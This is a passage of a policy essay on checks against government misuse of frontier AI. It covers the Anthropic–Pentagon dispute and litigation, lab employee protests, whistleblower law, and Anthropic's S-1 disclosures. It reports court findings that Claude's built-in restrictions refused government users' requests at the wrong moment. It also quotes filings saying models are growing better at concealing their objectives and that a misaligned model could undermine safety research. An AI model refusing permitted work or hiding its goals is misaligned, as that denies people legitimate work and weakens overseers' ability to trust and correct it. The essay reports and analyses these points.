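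Many agencies cut off Claude within days, including the Treasury and the State Department. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business much more easily than the business of everyone who worked with the Pentagon.

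The government's lawyers later backed away from the broadest reading. According to the law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers and, under a general license, to write software for some Pentagon systems. These concessions, which came only after Anthropic sued, made the sanctions much less dangerous to the company.

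Officials also kept talking to the company. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic briefed agencies on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. These talks support Ball's claim that the government and the developers depend on each other. Anthropic survived its dispute partly because officials wanted Mythos.

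### What the other suppliers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed lawful uses but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, backed by technical safeguards. In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". While the full contract and the military's use of the models remain secret, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI won much the same protection Anthropic had sought without a confrontation, or the Pentagon found a less scrupulous supplier.

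Other companies also moved to replace Anthropic. In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defense startups. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) described the migration off Anthropic as nearly complete in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and mentioned early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

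The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, but even if he exaggerated, the Pentagon still replaced a supplier it had called exquisite, and did so in about seven months.

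### One court for Anthropic, one for the Pentagon

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The designation before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, came under a different law from the one in Lin's case (Anthropic, 2026). Lin's case also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Lin blocked these measures on 26 March, while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Her evidence came largely from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic had kept the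 same two limits for years while the Pentagon praised it and cleared it for secret work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

Lin also found that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond before the punishment, and that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited. Congress wrote that law in 2010 for cases where an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. The law did not authorize Hegseth to make contractors boycott a company even in their unrelated business. Lin's decision left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

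The D.C. Circuit had already signaled a different view on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of interfering with the military's AI supply during a conflict. Outside groups filed many briefs for Anthropic. The signers included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, employees of OpenAI and Google, Ball, and Rozenshtein. The docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer.

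On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models" that shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority held that the president and the secretary, not judges, must balance such risks.

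This reasoning applies even if Anthropic wishes the military well and has no access to the model, because a model trained to avoid certain tasks might still refuse one at the wrong moment. Lin examined one such failure, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used specially adapted models and tested them before use, which makes a sudden refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out. A court that defers to the military will probably resolve the remaining doubt in the military's favor.

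The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The two rulings conflict less on this point than they seem to. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, which was all the D.C. Circuit had to review, but not why Trump also banned Claude at housing and health agencies or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company fits those measures better.

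Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. She later dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic's conduct met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority's case was easier under the 2018 law than it would have been under the older one, because the 2018 definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" instead of an adversary. But the definition still refers to sabotage, malicious functions and manipulation, and a company that announces its limits and writes them into a contract is doing something rather different.

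On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not ruled by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious contractors may therefore cut more ties than the ruling requires.

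### When Anthropic complied

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company complied. Officials in the Pentagon dispute had wanted Anthropic to permit more uses of Claude, whereas this time they wanted to limit who could use a new model. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos that spring, so it may have seen some merit in the request. It may also have wanted to avoid a second fight. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to an order it thought dangerous.

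The restriction shows how much influence the government has over a company it does not own. The June executive order had created no licensing power, yet a developer that was willing to sue the Pentagon still held back its product. That is reassuring to anyone worried about reckless companies, but it is a warning to anyone relying on companies to resist the government, because officials could use the same informal pressure to keep a powerful model from the public while they went on using it.

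### How much the refusals achieved

The table compares the four refusals by what the government eventually obtained and how much the public learned.

| Refusal | What the government obtained | Delay | When the public learned of it | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, after 2001 | Records from other carriers, but not from Qwest | None known | 2006 | No ruling on the refusal |
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | The communications it had asked for | About six months | 2013 | A precedent for the government |
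| Apple, 2016 | The phone's contents, through another firm | About six weeks | Immediately | No higher court ruled |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Other suppliers, but not unrestricted use of Claude | About seven months to replace Claude | Immediately | One ruling for each side; rehearing pending |

None of these companies stopped the government from doing something it was determined to do. Anthropic kept the Pentagon from using Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. It is also unclear how much Anthropic's two limits prevented, because Hegseth demanded the right to all lawful uses, but nobody has shown that the Pentagon was about to use Claude for mass surveillance or to run autonomous weapons.

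The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, and for most of that time the military kept using it under the old limits. The military could not expand its use of Claude, but its plans were not delayed by seven months. Even so, seven months is long enough for a court to act or for Congress to hold a hearing, and a delay of that length would matter a great deal in an attempted seizure of power. But a supplier can impose such a delay only while it is hard to replace. After spending most of a year removing Claude from Maven and other systems, the Pentagon has good reason to make its next supplier easier to remove.

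Publicity was the most valuable result of these refusals. Neither Qwest nor Yahoo could tell its customers what the government wanted, and the public debate came years too late to help them. Anthropic could argue openly about autonomous weapons and surveillance because its dispute was over unclassified contract terms, so anyone could judge the Pentagon's reasons. That advantage would shrink if officials made the same demand through a secret order, and a lab inside the government would have no contract to argue about.

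The lawsuits also forced officials to explain themselves under oath and hand over their emails. Without the lawsuits, the public would not know that Michael thought a deal was close the day after the designation, or that the government had no evidence Anthropic could disable a deployed model. Lin's injunction probably did more to protect the company than these disclosures did. Government lawyers pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring as proof that the designation had done little harm, but by then Lin had blocked most of the sanctions.

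Losing in court can leave other companies worse off than if nobody had sued. The Yahoo ruling helped the government win cooperation elsewhere, and the D.C. Circuit's decision could do the same. If it stands, a defense secretary may be able to exclude a supplier for insisting on limits on military use of its product, without showing that the supplier intends harm. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin's court that their members already feared this. A smaller developer, with less revenue and no model the NSA wanted, might well give in at the first threat.

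The dispute also left the hardest legal question open, since no court has yet decided whether a frontier developer could lawfully refuse if the government tried to compel it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, but he never did, because he could buy from its competitors. Apple's case left a similar question unanswered, also because the government found another way. A president who needed a capability that only one company had would have no such alternative, and would be much more likely to try compulsion.

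## Employees who leave, refuse or report wrongdoing

A company that gives in to the government still needs employees to do the work, and some of them may object. The economist Albert Hirschman described their options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organization from within through complaints, petitions or protests, which he called voice. Hirschman thought managers listen more closely when the people complaining could easily leave.

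A frontier researcher can leave easily only if another frontier employer exists, so Hayek's warning about a sole employer applies. A resignation also hurts an employer most when a rival gains the skills it loses. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. If the state had owned the only frontier project, they could have quit but not started a competitor. Researchers on the common H-1B work visa need another employer more urgently, because after a job ends they generally have 60 days to find a new one or leave the country.

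The option to leave can also weaken pressure for change from those who stay. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed inefficient even as it lost business to trucks, because the government covered its losses and the customers who would have complained loudest had left. A state AI project could likewise lose outside customers without financial harm. Each competing lab may instead lose its most principled employees to a rival and keep the compliant ones.

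A researcher who resigns still has to live with whatever AI former colleagues build, which is a reason to stay and try to influence it. Hirschman saw similar reasoning among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. The hope of preventing something worse kept many of them from resigning in public.

### Google's protests in 2018 and 2026

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the protest didn't deny the military the technology, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

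Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, and its employees faced a similar dispute a year later. As the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted both companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement hours after Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed one about two months later.

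Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent those two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he did not expect Google to care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but thought it could not easily replace a few stars. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean used his full influence inside Google.

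Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms, including a body to review military uses. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. More than 600 employees then asked Google's chief executive to reject classified work, but Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. Turner resigned. Dean left that summer, though there is no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

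The protests may have affected the Pentagon more than they affected Google. In March, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the employees' court brief added to their doubts. An employee protest can therefore make a company look like an unreliable supplier for years. The Pentagon's doubts did not last, and Google got the contract.

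Current and former Google employees told Nolan that they had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that protesters once used, and layoffs had made people more cautious. Google's main rivals had accepted similar terms. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Google could tell its staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

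A general license is also harder to protest against than a particular project. Maven had a specific purpose that employees could judge, while the 2026 contract allows any lawful government use on classified networks. The contract's language about surveillance and autonomous weapons is probably unenforceable. Employees also cannot report misuse they don't know about, and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that even Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI, according to 凤凰网.

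The objections continued after the signing. In May, 98 percent of the union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for union recognition, which they hoped would help end military use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026). A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, took leave the day after Google announced the deal and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of this had changed the contract by October.

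Competition gives employees a real choice only if the competitors behave differently, and people who leave Google over the deal have few frontier labs to choose from. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The eight include four of the six companies that signed the September accord, all but Anthropic and Meta.

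### What OpenAI's employees achieved

OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days. The threat was credible because a company as wealthy as Microsoft was ready to hire almost all of them at once.

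The revolt shows how powerful exit can be, but the employees used it to defeat a check. Only the board could fire the chief executive, and his staff kept it from removing him. Many of them also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. If a president took over a popular lab, its employees might be equally willing to protect its leader, for better or worse.

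OpenAI's staff had a more modest success in March 2026. The new Pentagon deal had angered employees and led some customers to boycott ChatGPT. Within days OpenAI was adding explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the contract. The staff's effect is hard to separate from the customers', and the company's own concern may have mattered too.

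Caitlin Kalinowski, who managed hardware for OpenAI's robotics team, resigned after OpenAI had announced the changes, so her departure cannot have caused them. She objected to allowing surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*. Her resignation showed outsiders that at least one senior employee still considered the agreement inadequate.

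Employees have also spoken out about safety, with mixed results. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, although *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not claim that one event caused the other. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, wanting to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. Coxon was a more useful witness because he had worked at two labs and could compare them, and a single national project would have no such witnesses.

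### Three people who see the same misuse

Suppose an agency uses a frontier model to compile files on the president's critics, and three people notice: an engineer at a private lab in California, a civil servant at an agency outside the intelligence community, and a Pentagon contractor's employee with a security clearance. The law treats these three people quite differently.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report dangers. These employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The full protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected when they report violations of the law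 itself, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It is unclear exactly where the line between the two groups falls. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the fully protected group.

The engineer's report might still fall outside SB 53. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific model behavior, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Files that officials deliberately compile on their critics would not qualify. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

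If the files were illegal, the engineer could rely on California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5. It protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager, or who refuses to take part in it. But the engineer would have to judge whether the files were illegal, and much of what Anthropic feared about AI surveillance may be lawful.

A state court would normally decide the case unless the engineer had agreed to private arbitration. SB 53 lets a judge order the company to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. Neither California law protects an employee who goes to a reporter instead. The company could fire the engineer and sue for breach of confidentiality, but the engineer would be very unlikely to go to prison unless the information was classified.

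The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to every state. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to Congress, regulators or managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement or an arbitration clause to prevent this.

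Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. An employee who reports a lawful danger would also have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill does not cover violations of state AI laws, refusals to follow unlawful orders, or disclosures to the press. It also leaves out people who test a lab's models while working for another organization. This omission is becoming more important because, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

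The bill has made little progress. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee that handles labor (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it there, with no recorded activity. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still urging the Senate to consider whistleblower protections. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

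The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects civil servants, is broader than SB 53 in that it covers abuse of authority as well as lawbreaking and danger to the public, so a civil servant would not need to prove that the files were illegal. Federal law also protects an employee who refuses an order that would require breaking the law.

A civil servant may even take information to a reporter if it is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, did so in 2003 after learning of plans to remove marshals from overnight flights. The government fired him in 2006. Nine years later, the Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that an agency's own secrecy regulation could not take away his whistleblower protection.

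The Office of Special Counsel investigates most of these complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board decides them, subject to review by an appeals court. The president now has more control over both bodies. Trump dismissed the special counsel and a board member in early 2025, and the board then went about six months without enough members to decide cases. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot prevent such dismissals. Employees can take classified evidence only to approved recipients, such as an inspector general, whom the president can also remove.

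**The cleared contractor.** Federal law protects contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing to a manager, an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. If an employee alleges retaliation, the inspector general investigates and the head of the agency decides whether the contractor retaliated. On a Pentagon contract, that would be the defense secretary, who might have ordered the program the employee reported. The employee can then sue in federal court.

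Contractors at intelligence agencies fall under a different law, which leaves enforcement to the president and provides no comparable route to court. Any cleared worker can also lose their clearance, which can end the career of someone whose skills are useful mainly on classified projects. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears civil servants' appeals cannot review the merits of such decisions. A separate law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but appeals remain inside the executive branch.

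| | Lab engineer in California | Civil servant | Contractor with a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Almost anyone if unclassified; approved officials if classified | Managers, inspectors general, Congress and certain officials |
| Main protection | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Whistleblower Protection Act | Contractor whistleblower laws |
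| Who decides | State court, or an arbitrator | Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court | Agency head, then a federal court; usually no court for intelligence contractors |
| Telling a reporter | Firing and a lawsuit | Often protected if unclassified; prison if classified | Firing; prison if classified |

A takeover might therefore give many lab employees better legal rights, as long as the wrongdoing was unclassified. But a military AI project would classify most of its important work. Private ownership does not solve this problem, because an OpenAI or Google employee with a clearance who works on a classified contract is already in much the same position as the contractor. The number of such employees will probably grow. This check may depend more on how much of a lab's work is secret than on who owns the lab.

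### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden is the hard case because he exposed a program that much of the government had approved. In 2013 he was working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA office in Hawaii. He gave journalists a large collection of secret documents, including an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The Justice Department charged him with theft and two violations of the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since 2013.

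Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors first. The NSA said it found only an email in which he asked a legal question, and a House committee later accused him of exaggerating his efforts. Either way, official channels offered him little. The whistleblower law for contractors then excluded intelligence agencies. The surveillance court had also approved the collection of call records, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it, so he would have been reporting the program to people who had already accepted it.

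Snowden's disclosure nevertheless changed the law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection, and weeks later Congress ended it. USA Today's 2006 story had relied on unnamed sources, but Snowden had documents, which officials could not easily deny.

Snowden's leak also did harm. Many of the documents concerned spying on foreign countries and did not reveal abuses against Americans. The government says they damaged intelligence operations, though most of its evidence remains classified. At trial, Snowden could not have argued that the public benefit justified the leak, because American courts do not recognize that defense under the Espionage Act. A law protecting everything he released would let any employee decide which secrets a democracy may keep, while protecting none of it would have left an unlawful program running longer.

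Snowden's leak shows that one contractor with access to the right files could expose a state AI project. But documents about the call records program reached the public about twelve years after it began in 2001, and a plan to seize power could succeed in a tiny fraction of that time. Agencies have tightened their monitoring of employees since the leak, and AI would make that monitoring easier.

### Leaving the Manhattan Project

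The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AI project. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were building a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. According to his 1985 account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, a file that accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Chadwick told Rotblat about the file, and Rotblat showed that some of it was false. He was free to go, but the intelligence chief insisted that he not tell his colleagues why. The official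 explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

His exit did almost nothing to check the project. The project could carry on without one physicist, and his colleagues did not learn that anyone thought the work was no longer justified. He could not join a rival project or warn the public. Coxon, by contrast, could publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic on the day he resigned.

Leo Szilard protested from within the Manhattan Project instead. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had announced its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, would not let the petition circulate there. Because the project was secret, Szilard had to send the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves,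 who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The army then classified the petition, so Szilard could not publish it.

The petition might well have failed even if Truman had read it, because his senior advisers had already recommended using the bomb. A better test of the scientists' influence came after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The government still owned the technology, so the scientists' experience suggests that secrecy, more than state ownership, had made them powerless.

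### What keeps lab employees quiet

Private labs also have ways to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported its terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

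Such restrictions remain. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she may never criticize Google, and that people there feared for their careers if they spoke up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and that uncertainty alone may discourage other employees from speaking up.

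Owning company shares can keep employees quiet even without an agreement requiring silence. An employee who holds several million dollars' worth loses money if a disclosure damages the company. Retaliation can also cost an employee unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover unvested shares explicitly, because courts have not settled whether workers can recover them. The 2023 revolt suggests how strongly employees may defend a company when their savings depend on it.

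Civil servants' salaries do not depend on whether their agency looks good, and most of them can appeal if the government fires them after a trial period. Most private employees in the United States have no such right, so a lab can usually dismiss its staff without giving a reason. A national project staffed by career officials might therefore have more people who could object without much risk to their income than a private lab does.

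That advantage has been shrinking. In early 2026 the government finalized a rule that lets the president remove appeal rights from career officials in jobs that influence policy. It expected the rule to affect about 50,000 people. The leaders of a national AI project would be obvious candidates to lose those rights. The government might also staff the project mainly with contractors, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin implies. Contractors would not have a civil servant's protection.

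### When AI replaces the people who could object

The chance that someone reports a misuse depends heavily on how many people know about it. The formula for detection by rival labs also works for individual employees. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of speaking up. If 500 people know, somebody will almost certainly report the misuse. If 50 know, the chance is about 39 percent, and if five know, it is about 5 percent.

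These figures are illustrative, and real employees influence one another. A first resignation may encourage others to speak, or a first punishment may silence everyone. But the calculation shows why secrecy and automation have a similar effect, since both can leave few people who understand the whole project. The Manhattan Project did this by dividing its work. A lab whose AI does most of the research could do it by employing only a dozen people, whether a company or the government owned it.

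Some employees think automation has already weakened them. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that falling headcounts made it harder to organize the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven. An engineer who resigned over that project said companies hoped AI might replace engineers like her. Turner's strategy assumed a few people were still irreplaceable. If he was right, those people have more influence for now than one would guess from an ordinary petition, but they would lose it once AI could do their work.

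Congress could require labs to keep people involved. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the federal government's AI testing center require developers to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The rule is meant to keep AI under human control, but it would also keep people in place who could refuse or report an order. Their ability to do so would depend on whether they understood the work well enough to recognize misuse. The testing center is part of the executive branch, so it might be reluctant to enforce the rule against a project that the president ran.

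## Investors and the press as outside scrutiny

Securities law entitles a lab's investors to certain information and lets them sue if it is false. Reporters can't legally compel a company to disclose information, but they can publish what insiders tell them. A secret state project would have no investors and would give reporters much less to work with. How much that would matter depends on how well investors and reporters can detect misuse now.

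### What a listed company has to disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. For a first sale this is usually a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus, a document for buyers that covers the company's finances, owners, major lawsuits and main risks. After the sale, the company publishes audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter. It must also report certain events within four business days, such as the departure of its chief executive or a serious hack, but misuse of its products is not one of the listed events.

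A company's disclosures must generally cover material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A misuse of AI could be immaterial because it involved little money. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about $25 million a quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the agreement would have supplied about 0.15 percent of it. The SEC tells companies to consider more than size, and a small sum can be material if it conceals something illegal. But a lab might never have to disclose a small contract that was alarming but lawful.

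Investors enforce much of the law on company disclosures through private lawsuits. The SEC does not vouch for what a company files, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice to that effect. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care. Investors who buy later can sue for fraud, but they have to prove intent or recklessness. People harmed by the company's AI cannot sue under these laws unless they also traded its shares.

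Investors also learn little about secret work. SEC rules keep classified information out of public filings. Federal law lets the head of a security agency, with the president's authority, excuse a company from normal record-keeping on national security matters. A shareholder might learn how much a lab earned from the government, but not what its AI did for the NSA.

### What Anthropic told its investors

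Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and sold its first public shares on 19 November at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering of its kind. The S-1's section on risks is about 69,800 words long. Meta's was 15,600 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

The safety warnings are unusual for a document meant to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It warned that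 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

A long list of warnings is weaker evidence of candor than it looks, because warnings protect the company against buyers who might later claim that it hid a risk. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thinks the company played down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

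Investors learned more about Anthropic's troubles with the government from its prospectus, in which the company confirmed that the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The restriction therefore rested on a formal legal power over exports, yet Americans lost access too. Some analysts had pointed out the regulatory risk to investors at the time, including one quoted in Fortune (2026).

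Anthropic also expects that its views on AI policy could make it a target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might face investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, and that it would continue its political advocacy anyway. The company also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company fears visa action against its employees. The government approved H-1B visas for 219 of them between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, and it has proposed ending the 60 days that H-1B workers get to find a new job.

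Nolan describes a narrower disclosure on military use. Anthropic presented high-tech surveillance as something authoritarian governments might build, and the Pentagon dispute as a threat to its reputation and sales. Securities law requires little more. Investors need to know whether the dispute will cost the company money, and they can judge that without knowing whether Amodei was right about surveillance.

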